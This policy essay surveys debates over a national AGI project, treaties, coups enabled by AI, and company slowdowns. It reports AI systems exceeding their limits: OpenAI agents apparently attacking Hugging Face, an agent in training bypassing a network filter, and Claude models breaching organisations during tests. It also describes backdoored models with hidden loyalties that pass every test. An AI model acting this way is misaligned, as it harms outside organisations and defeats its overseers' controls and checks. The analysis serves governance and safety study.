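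### Whether countries could check a treaty

Katzke and Futerman argue that an agreement not to build superintelligence is more realistic than Aschenbrenner thought. They assign a payoff of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to both countries racing, and 0 to holding back alone. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. Inspections would only have to keep each government's confidence above that level, even if they missed some violations.

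In another of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. If inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, below the risk of losing control, the same government would stop.

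Aschenbrenner would answer that a country able to cheat and win would get much more than 2 for racing alone. Whether he is right depends mostly on how dangerous the government thinks superintelligence is. A government that expects to control it will want to win, while one that fears losing control will not want to build it even if nobody else is trying. Aschenbrenner assumes that leaders who take AI seriously enough to worry about safety would worry even more about falling behind, whereas Katzke and Futerman assume that they would see a race as suicidal. Leaders could easily believe both, and those in Washington and Beijing might weigh the two beliefs differently.

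The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman use, argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a country is complying but not so much that it becomes less secure. Inspectors in an American data centre, for example, might learn how the armed forces use AI. The problem is smallest when a weapon is easy to tell from civilian products and the economy does not depend on it. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody yet depends on its results.

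The largest data centres also train and run commercial models, and an inspector can't tell from a building's size whether the next model will be a better chatbot or an automated researcher. If an intelligence explosion comes mainly from software, as Aschenbrenner expected, it could happen on chips that were supposed to be serving customers. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing, which companies would be reluctant to show them.

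A limit on computing power would also go out of date. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Aschenbrenner estimated, a model that needed 100,000 chips at the start of the treaty would need about 1,000 four years later. The number of sites to inspect would grow from a few dozen to thousands. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. They would also rely on whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices built into the chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, whatever governments agree to.

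A treaty that lasted ten years might still be worth having, since it would give researchers far more time than the six months in Aschenbrenner's example. His own plan also needs inspections. To enforce the non-proliferation regime he wanted, the winner would have to detect secret projects all over the world, though it would have superintelligence to help.

Enforcing the treaty would resemble MAIM. Katzke and Futerman don't think it would need a standing threat of air strikes, because the fear that a violation would lead to war might be enough to deter one. MAIM relies on the same fear, which works only as long as governments can find the data centres.

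Rendall and colleagues suggest that rival countries share what they learn about alignment, a more modest kind of cooperation that would not need inspections. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

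AI safety methods may be harder to share because they can also make a model more useful. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make language models follow their users' intentions, but it also helped turn those models into products like ChatGPT. Methods for detecting deception or securing a test site would reveal less about how to make a model more useful, and a country could publish them whether or not it was racing.

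## One government project or several competing companies

If the United States is going to build AGI regardless of the dangers of a race, it could merge the leading companies into one state-led project or let them compete under government rules. Aschenbrenner wanted a merger partly for speed and security, but also because he thought no private person should command a weapon as powerful as superintelligence, a concern unrelated to China.

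### The chain of command

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that democracies had long ago settled that elected governments should control the armed forces, and that superintelligence would at first be the most powerful weapon in existence. He asked readers to imagine Elon Musk in command of the nuclear arsenal. He warned that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and that an ordinary employee could go rogue unnoticed because the companies vetted nobody. He therefore thought that leaving superintelligence to private executives was more radical than The Project.

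He called this a "Burkean argument", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who trusted old institutions more than newly designed ones. Courts, elections, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for more than two centuries. He wrote that the AI companies' special arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested".

He evidently meant the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. A nonprofit's board controlled the company, and the board's stated duty was to put humanity ahead of any investor. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86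 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

A board's legal power has little effect if the staff and the main investor can take the business elsewhere. But the episode also shows that OpenAI's leaders needed their employees' cooperation, which limited their power to some extent. Aschenbrenner expected this limit to disappear. He wrote in a footnote that a chief executive planning a coup would not need the staff, because AI would already have replaced most of them.

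That footnote also weakens his case for the government, since a president with obedient machines would not need the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants either, as Katzke and Futerman warned. Two centuries of experience are weak evidence about a government that does not have to act through large numbers of people. Nuclear weapons are a poor comparison because a president can't run a country by threatening to bomb its cities, whereas superintelligence could do the everyday work of government.

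### What a merger would change

Two weeks after the Commission's report, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared a single project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world could handle the transition to advanced AI. They called their analysis a rough research note and drew cautious conclusions.

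They were most confident that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can compete too, and regulation could slow separate companies. Competition also has some good effects, since rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Amodei says, for example, that he asks new recruits to Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls it a "cool dynamic" but objects that Anthropic must race to superintelligence to set the example, which induces others to race too.

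Several projects also mean several chances to build a system that nobody can control. If five companies each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 23%. The companies' chances are not independent, because they use similar methods and learn from each other's accidents, so the true figure would be lower, though still higher than for one equally careful project.

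Hadshar and Davidson could not say whether a merger would make the race with China better or worse. Pooling chips should speed up American work and lengthen the lead, but China might respond by centralising its own effort, perhaps more efficiently. They added that a government project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas, and that China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. They also argued that it would be politically hard to stop a project created to beat China for safety reasons at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, because his safety case depends on the project using its lead to slow down for safety.

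Hadshar and Davidson were also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection. But it would be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be more determined, and a very large project could have more staff and buildings than the separate companies combined. They thought a merger was more likely to keep model weights from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have more reason than ever to try. They also saw no reason in principle why the government could not protect several companies, but noted that they were not security experts. The Harrises' interviews, which found supply-chain weaknesses that no single company could fix, support Aschenbrenner more than Hadshar and Davidson on security.

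The fourth effect, concentration of power, decided their verdict. A single project would be much more powerful than any one of several companies, and no competitor would have the expertise to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI. And it would be closer to the White House, because several companies would have to share the president's attention. Hadshar and Davidson were sure that a merger would concentrate power, but unsure whether the increase would be slight or enormous.

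For this reason, their best guess was that a merger would be "probably net bad". They were more confident that the question was uncertain, writing, "If you are very confident that centralizing would be good — you shouldn't be." They named views that would change their minds, including that only a merged project could be secure, that regulation could not restrain competing companies, and that China lacked the chips to speed up. They also put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. A reader who thinks it is much higher would have more reason to support a merger to stop companies racing each other, but only if it did not intensify the race with China.

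### Whether a single project is inevitable

Hadshar and Davidson agreed with Aschenbrenner that if a national project is inevitable, it should start early, but they did not think it was inevitable. They argued that rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. As a hypothetical example, if training AGI costs $100 billion and the market for it is worth $250 billion, two companies that split the market would each earn $125 billion. That is more than the cost of training, so the second company has a reason to enter.

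Even without a government project, one company might gain a monopoly if its AI took over AI research and it pulled away from the others. One proposal was for the government to require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. How much this would help depends on the speed of progress. By Aschenbrenner's figures, effective compute was growing about tenfold a year, so rivals would be about a year behind. If algorithms improved 100,000-fold in a year, as he expected during an intelligence explosion, rivals would be only about ten weeks behind.

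The rule would therefore keep companies closer together when a lead was most dangerous. It would also give spies more places from which to steal powerful models. Keeping several projects in balance would prevent any one of them from having a comfortable lead, so it would give up the time that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety work.

### How a small group could take over

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, examined the danger of concentrated power. Anyone who tries to seize a country today needs thousands of people to help or at least stand aside, and any of them may refuse, resign or talk. The paper described how AI could remove the need for their cooperation.

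A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. He could do this gradually and openly, as a way of saving money, and an automated tax office or police force would have no employees who could leak the plan.

Someone with access to the training process could also hide the loyalty, making a system that behaves normally in every test but serves one person when it matters. If that system then helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to every later model, including those that the armed forces bought.

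Exclusive access is the danger most closely tied to a merger. A few people might be able to use systems far better than human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, while Congress, the courts and the press had only older ones. If several companies had similar systems, plotters in one of them would face opponents with comparable tools, whereas plotters in a single project might be the only people with such tools.

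Competition is an imperfect protection against a takeover, because every company adds another chief executive who might attempt one. The researchers listed the leaders of AI projects among the most likely plotters, along with heads of state and military officials. Having several projects is safer only if the others stay close enough to stop one that goes wrong. The researchers advised governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it was necessary to reduce other risks, and to design any central project so that it could not be used for a coup.

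The danger also extends to people outside the United States. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a large intelligence explosion in which the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government without anyone planning it. This would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, and most people living under it would have had no vote on who controlled the project. Aschenbrenner's constitutional checks protect Americans, but even if they worked perfectly, foreigners would have only the promises he wanted the United States to make.

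### Safeguards for a central project

Hadshar and Davidson suggested that if the government merged the companies, it could limit the merged project to training and testing the underlying models. The project would have to share slightly older versions with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell the results. The government could also bar the project from lobbying or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson considered such rules weaker than competition, because the government could change them, while competing companies would lose customers if they stopped selling their best products.

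The most detailed plan for governing a central project is *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse took no position on whether there should be such a project, but she identified one advantage. Companies publish safety policies with thresholds at which they would stop, but competition weakens these policies, and Anthropic's allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival pulled ahead. A single project could set one threshold and keep to it without pressure from domestic rivals.

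She wanted any member of the technical staff to be able to halt a training run immediately, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. The employee would contact one designated person, who served in rotation and had no dealings with the model, so that a persuasive system could not talk that person out of the halt. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. Staff could also dispute a decision anonymously through a representative, as engineers can at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

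A board of technical experts with legal power from Congress would oversee the staff. Before each major step, such as starting a training run or using a new model for research, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step was acceptably safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. The nuclear regulator's equivalent standard is that a reactor design should suffer a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse conceded that nobody can yet make a case of that quality for a system much more capable than today's, so the board would probably have to order pauses.

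She took a warning from the Manhattan Project. In 1945 an Interim Committee advised the president on atomic energy, and a panel of four physicists advised the committee. The panel's advice was not binding, and many of the project's scientists disagreed with the panel about using the bomb on Japan. She therefore wanted the experts on the board itself, with voting power.

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan still has two weaknesses. The first is that a board is a weak check on a president who can remove its members. She modelled the plan on inspectors general, who audit federal agencies, and on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members need Senate confirmation. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, and in June he dismissed one of the nuclear commissioners. The second is that a safety case would mainly test whether the system does what its operators want, and someone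 planning a coup would need a perfectly obedient system. She left the concentration of power outside the scope of her study, though she wrote that it deserved serious attention.

*AI-Enabled Coups* has a better answer to the second problem. It recommends building AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and having independent experts test models for hidden loyalties. It also recommends that the armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier, and that no one person direct enough military systems to take power. A complete merger would leave the armed forces with only one supplier.

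### A project shared between countries

Some researchers would rather share control among governments. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954, is the best-known model. Each member state has one vote, and members pay according to their national income. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available. These rules suit particle physics, but an AGI laboratory that followed them would have to give its discoveries to everyone, including states its members feared.

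In an interview for Forethought's newsletter, Hadshar discussed Intelsat as a different model. The United States and mostly friendly countries founded it in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members had votes in proportion to their investment, and the American partner, a private company called Comsat, began with about 61% of the votes. Permanent agreements in 1973 capped any member's share at 40%. Intelsat sold a useful service and paid its members a return, so countries had a reason to join even though the Americans dominated it. An AGI version would treat the technology as commercial infrastructure.

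Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a full design and a draft treaty, and tentatively concludes that such a project would be feasible and desirable. Shared ownership would give allies a real veto, which Aschenbrenner's coalition might not. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own network. If China did the same with AGI, the coalition would still be in a race and would have to make decisions by committee.

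### Whether companies can slow down together

Aschenbrenner thought that safety might require American companies to "spend some of our lead" together, but that competition could push them all to race through the intelligence explosion. In 2024 there was little evidence for or against this. The first real test of the idea came in 2026.

The companies' staff largely agreed with him about the problem. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to pace progress across the industry. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask it to take over their companies.

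OpenAI then slowed down alone, though only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in training bypassed a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). It also shelved the October release of its next model, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

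Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses show that companies can stop despite competition. They are weaker evidence about the situation Aschenbrenner described, because both companies were reacting to failures that had already embarrassed them, and each decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

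The Hugging Face attack is also evidence on whether a single project would be safer. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. The failure became public because the victim was independent and free to speak. If a secret government project accidentally attacked another part of the government, the government might classify the incident, and outside researchers might never be able to investigate it.

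On 12 September Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes the three steps he proposed. Companies would admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits, and governments would seek an agreement with China. Altman promised to match the first step, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*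 (September 2026).

The second step could breach antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to delay their products. Amodei wanted limited exemptions for safety. By November, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, were advising companies on how to reduce this risk. Even a voluntary slowdown would therefore need some government help, though much less than a merger would.

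Anthropic's next move was more costly, and no incident had forced it. On 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others would follow. Smaller research runs continued. Six weeks is about a quarter of the six months that Aschenbrenner wanted a leader to be able to spend, and the Bulgarian news site Actualno noted that Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier in November.

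Its rivals did not stop. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed people, but UA.News does not report that OpenAI matched the delay. So far one company has put itself at a real disadvantage while its competitors carried on, which is close to what Aschenbrenner predicted.

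Amodei drew a similar lesson but preferred a law to a merger, saying that only legislation could ensure wide compliance. Anthropic already bars any new model that advances the frontier from research on its successors for 14 days, except safety research, and he wanted Congress to require 60 to 90 days. If each new model took a month to build the next, a company could build 12 models a year without a wait, about eight with a 14-day wait, and about three with a 90-day wait. Research would slow less than this suggests, because the company could keep using its older models during the wait.

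Aschenbrenner had dismissed this kind of regulation as too slow for an intelligence explosion, but a fixed waiting period does not require officials to make hard decisions every week, and it would give them more time to make those decisions. Inspectors would still have to know which model had done which work, and Chinese companies would not have to wait.

Critics distrust whoever would control the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower one. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, distrusts the regulator. He complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. His objection applies much more strongly to a government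 project, because the same officials would also own the system.

It is also unclear whether a merged project would have been more cautious in 2026. The September accord at the White House left safety controls to the companies, and Trump remained opposed to international limits on superintelligence. If The Project had existed, Trump would have decided whether to pause after the Hugging Face attack.

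## What AI companies asked for and what Washington did

In 2024 the leaders of the companies that Aschenbrenner expected to merge adopted much of his case, above all the warnings about China and stolen model weights. They asked the government for electricity, building permits, help with security and controls on chip exports, but they never asked for a merger. Washington gave them much of what they requested, but it left the models privately owned and spent very little public money on building them.

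### OpenAI's requests

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published "Who will control the future of AI?" in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024, seven weeks after Aschenbrenner's essays came out. He presented a choice between a democratic future for AI, led by the United States and its allies, and an authoritarian one, and claimed that "there is no third option" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*).

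Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) lists Altman's four requests. He wanted government and industry to develop defences against the theft of model weights and training data, and to build far more data centres and power plants. He also wanted clear rules on chip exports and foreign investment, and an international body to set norms. He suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency and ICANN, which manages internet domain names, as models for this body. The IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants, while ICANN is a private non-profit that governments can advise but do not run, so Altman left open whether he wanted anyone to be able to inspect OpenAI.

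Aschenbrenner would have agreed with Altman about theft and power plants, but they explained the American lead differently. Altman credited a political system that had "empowered U.S. companies, entrepreneurs, and academics". By that reasoning, a merger under government control would damage what produced the lead. Aschenbrenner thought the same companies were so careless with their secrets that China would soon have them.

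Safety advocates thought Altman's article lacked substance. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, agreed with Altman on cybersecurity and export controls but wanted Congress to act more decisively on safety. According to GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, the article implied that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

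OpenAI supplied the details over the following months. On 13 November 2024, six days before the Commission's report, it presented an infrastructure blueprint in Washington. The blueprint proposed "AI economic zones" with faster permits, a law to get long-distance power lines built, and small reactors that would draw on the Navy's nuclear experience. OpenAI also wanted the government to commit to buying energy, which would reduce the risk to lenders financing expensive plants. The Commission's proposed multiyear contracts would have worked similarly.

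In its *Economic Blueprint* of January 2025, OpenAI claimed that investors around the world had $175 billion ready for AI projects, and that the money would go to Chinese-backed projects if the United States did not attract it. Comparing AI to the car, OpenAI argued that Britain had held back its early car industry with a law requiring someone to walk ahead of each vehicle with a red flag. The comparison reflects a concern about regulation and is not a request for state ownership.

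In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and the equipment in them. On $100 billion of spending, the credit would cost the Treasury $35 billion. In November the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a government "backstop" for its borrowing, but withdrew the word within a day. Altman then said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He thought it might make sense for governments to build and own computing centres if they kept the profits. This was the closest he came to supporting a public project, and it would have covered the computers but not the models.

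### The entente strategy

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and mental health. Its section on peace contains the fullest strategy for an AI race that any company leader published that year. Amodei thought AI could serve propaganda and surveillance as easily as free debate, so democracies would have to work for an outcome that favoured them.

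Amodei's "entente strategy" begins with a coalition of democracies gaining a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. To do this, the coalition secures its supply chain, builds quickly, and denies its adversaries chips and the machines that make them. It then uses AI to achieve military superiority (the "stick") and offers a share of the benefits (the "carrot") to any country that supports it. As more countries accept, the remaining opponents become isolated, until they too are better off taking the offer than competing with a stronger enemy. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracy seemed to have won.

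Much of Amodei's proposal matches Aschenbrenner's plan, including the comparison with Atoms for Peace. It also has the same weakness, because the offer comes just when the rival has most reason to distrust it. But Amodei did not propose that governments take over the laboratories, and his essay has little about who inside the coalition would command the systems that gave it military superiority, a question Aschenbrenner had addressed with his chain of command.

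Amodei explained why chips mattered in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), a reply to the alarm over DeepSeek's R1. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to need at least tens of billions of dollars and millions of chips, many times what DeepSeek had. He argued that if China could get millions of chips, there would be two AI powers, and China might pull ahead in military uses by directing more of its talent and money to them. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time, and they might make their advantage last because AI could help build better AI.

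The argument depends on the same feedback as Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion. Without it, China would get its millions of chips a few years later and the advantage would end. Amodei was aware of this and claimed only that a lasting advantage was possible. He also had a commercial reason to want Chinese competitors kept short of chips. But in September 2025 Anthropic gave up revenue for the same policy when it stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. It estimated the loss in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

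### Early opponents of state control

Altman compared AI development to the Manhattan Project in private before the comparison became public. In May 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he emailed Elon Musk to ask whether the firm should "start a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought that if someone was going to build AGI, it would be good if Google did not get there first. They founded OpenAI that December.

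The investor Marc Andreessen was the most outspoken opponent of government control in 2024. That December he said in interviews that Biden administration officials had told him not to fund AI start-ups, because a few large companies would build AI under close government control. By his account, they said the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same with the mathematics behind AI. Andreessen had by then campaigned for Trump, and his account of the private meeting is partisan. But he gave the meeting as a reason for supporting Trump, and people who shared his view went on to shape the new administration's AI policy.

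Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, wanted the United States to win the AI race without a national AGI project. The day after Trump's inauguration, he published a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI war". He also called for more federal spending on computing power and on data, which his company sold. Six weeks later he co-wrote the paper on mutual assured AI malfunction, which argued against a Manhattan Project. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has favoured international research modelled on CERN.

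Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed with Aschenbrenner about export controls. In May 2025 he called them a failure, saying they had halved Nvidia's market share in China and encouraged Chinese rivals. Nvidia would have been the main supplier to any national project, but it wanted to keep selling to China, which the project was meant to beat.

### From Biden's memorandum to Stargate

President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, between Amodei's essay and the Commission's report. It made tracking foreign spying on American AI companies a top priority for the intelligence agencies and directed them to warn the companies about threats. It also directed the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Companies would still pay for and own their models and decide when to release them. The memorandum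 provided some of the protection that Aschenbrenner wanted, but companies did not have to accept it, and the memorandum did not specify how they should respond to warnings.

In January 2025, in his last week in office, Biden also ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land for large AI data centres, with the developers paying the full cost.

Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day and announced Stargate on his second, standing beside Altman, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investor SoftBank. Stargate, a new company, planned to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, put in the first equity. SoftBank ran the finances and OpenAI ran operations. The government put in no money and received no shares or board seat, though Trump promised to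 use emergency powers to help it get electricity.

Stargate would cost many times more than the Manhattan Project, even after adjusting for inflation. Musk replied that the partners did not have the money. By September 2025 they had announced plans for sites with nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment. Dubach calls Stargate functionally a public-private partnership for national security "under commercial wrapping". That overstates the government's role, because the president supported the project but could not tell OpenAI which model to train there.

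### The Action Plan and chip exports

*Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, listed more than 90 federal actions, most of which removed obstacles for companies. On the same day, Trump signed one order to speed up permits for data centres and another to promote exports of American AI, from chips to models, to allies and partners.

Two of the plan's less noticed items resemble parts of the 2024 proposals. It called for security standards for data centres that serve the military and intelligence agencies, and for the Defense Department to sign agreements with cloud companies giving it priority access to their computers in a national emergency. These agreements would give the government priority for computing time, as a DX rating does for hardware. In both cases the company would keep the machines and the government would pay for what it used.

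The Action Plan also encouraged American companies to release open models. Aschenbrenner had warned in a footnote to Situational Awareness that open-sourcing superintelligence would give the Chinese Communist Party free access to it. He did not object to open models a couple of years behind the frontier, but the plan included no such delay.

The day after the plan came out, the Energy Department named four sites for private data centres on its land. They included Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium, and Paducah in Kentucky, where the government enriched it later. Companies would pay for and own the buildings, and choose what to run in them. The trillion-dollar cluster may therefore still be built on a Manhattan Project site, but it would be privately owned and used.

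On chips, Washington moved away from what both Aschenbrenner and Amodei wanted. In May 2025 it scrapped a Biden rule, due to take effect that month, that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. In August it allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a weakened chip, in return for giving the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25% share. At Davos the next month, Amodei said selling such chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The November 2026 limits on renting computing power abroad closed one route to the chips but did not end these sales.

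The Gulf states also gained. Aschenbrenner had argued against building there, asking Dwarkesh Patel, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" Dubach reports that by 2026 a Stargate campus with an eventual capacity of 5 gigawatts was under construction in the United Arab Emirates, and that the administration had authorised the sale of 70,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips to an Emirati and a Saudi company. Supporters of the sales argued that Gulf states would turn to China if they could not buy American chips. Aschenbrenner worried about who would physically control the machines in a crisis, which a sales contract does not determine.

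Jacob Helberg, who had defended the Commission's AGI programme to Reuters, was by then running economic policy at the State Department. In December 2025 he launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia were among the first to sign, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January. Pax Silica is the closest Washington has come to building Aschenbrenner's coalition. Its members promise to cooperate on supplies, but they do not pool their researchers, share a model or get a say in how the United States uses AI, and some are not democracies.

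### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, a year after the Commission asked for a Manhattan Project, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission to speed up science with AI. The order, which the blog Moon of Alabama (2025) reprinted, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and places the United States in a race for "global technology dominance" in AI.

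He gave the Energy Department a different task. Its 17 national laboratories hold some of the world's fastest supercomputers and decades of experimental data. The department is to connect these into one platform, train scientific models on the data, and use AI agents to plan experiments and robotic laboratories to carry them out. The research covers fields including fusion, new materials, biotechnology and chips. The department hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade. According to Fanatical Futurist's *The White House Launches America's Manhattan Project for Science and Innovation* (2025), the department had nine months to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem.

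Its private collaborators include industrial firms such as GE Aerospace, Micron and the lithium producer Albemarle. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other AI companies signed agreements in December 2025. The AI companies contribute their existing models and keep them. The order requires the department to write the policies that will decide who owns new discoveries, including those that AI systems make.

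The order included no new money and depends on Congress for funding. The department announced about $320 million of initial investments that December. Its Office of Science, which funds most of the basic research at the laboratories, has an annual budget of a little over $8 billion, so even a generous Congress would be spending billions. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026, according to *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the company. That is about ten times the Office of Science's annual budget.

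| | Aschenbrenner's Project | The Commission's programme | The Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Superintelligence before China | AGI before China | Faster research with AI |
| Public money | Trillions of dollars | Unspecified | Hundreds of millions at first, perhaps billions |
| Owner of the frontier models | A joint venture with the government, or merged contractors | Not stated; probably the companies | The companies |
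| Who decides | Officials in a military-style chain of command | The executive branch, through contracts | The Energy Department, for the platform only |
| Sign of success | A decisive lead | A system that surpasses people at every task | More discoveries |

The Genesis Mission also has a political purpose that neither 2024 proposal shared. In *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*, Malmgren (2026) welcomes it as part of an effort by Trump and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to take control of science away from its established bureaucracy. Her argument is mostly about how scientists resist new ideas, and she treats the American scientific establishment as at least as much of a rival as Beijing.

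The Genesis Mission could still help a later AGI project by providing the government with staff, secure computers and experience of working with the companies. The Manhattan Project also began with scattered university research. But the Genesis Mission uses frontier models without trying to advance them, and its managers could meet every target while the companies reached AGI outside it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

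In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together they were worth at most $800 million, about 0.1% of what the largest technology companies planned to spend the following year. Claude was already in use on classified networks, the first such model cleared for them, according to Dubach.

The relationship with Anthropic broke down over who would decide how the military could use Claude. The company's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Axios' *Future of Defense* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until a Friday evening to provide unfettered access or face harsh penalties. Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain or to compel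 it under the Defense Production Act. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

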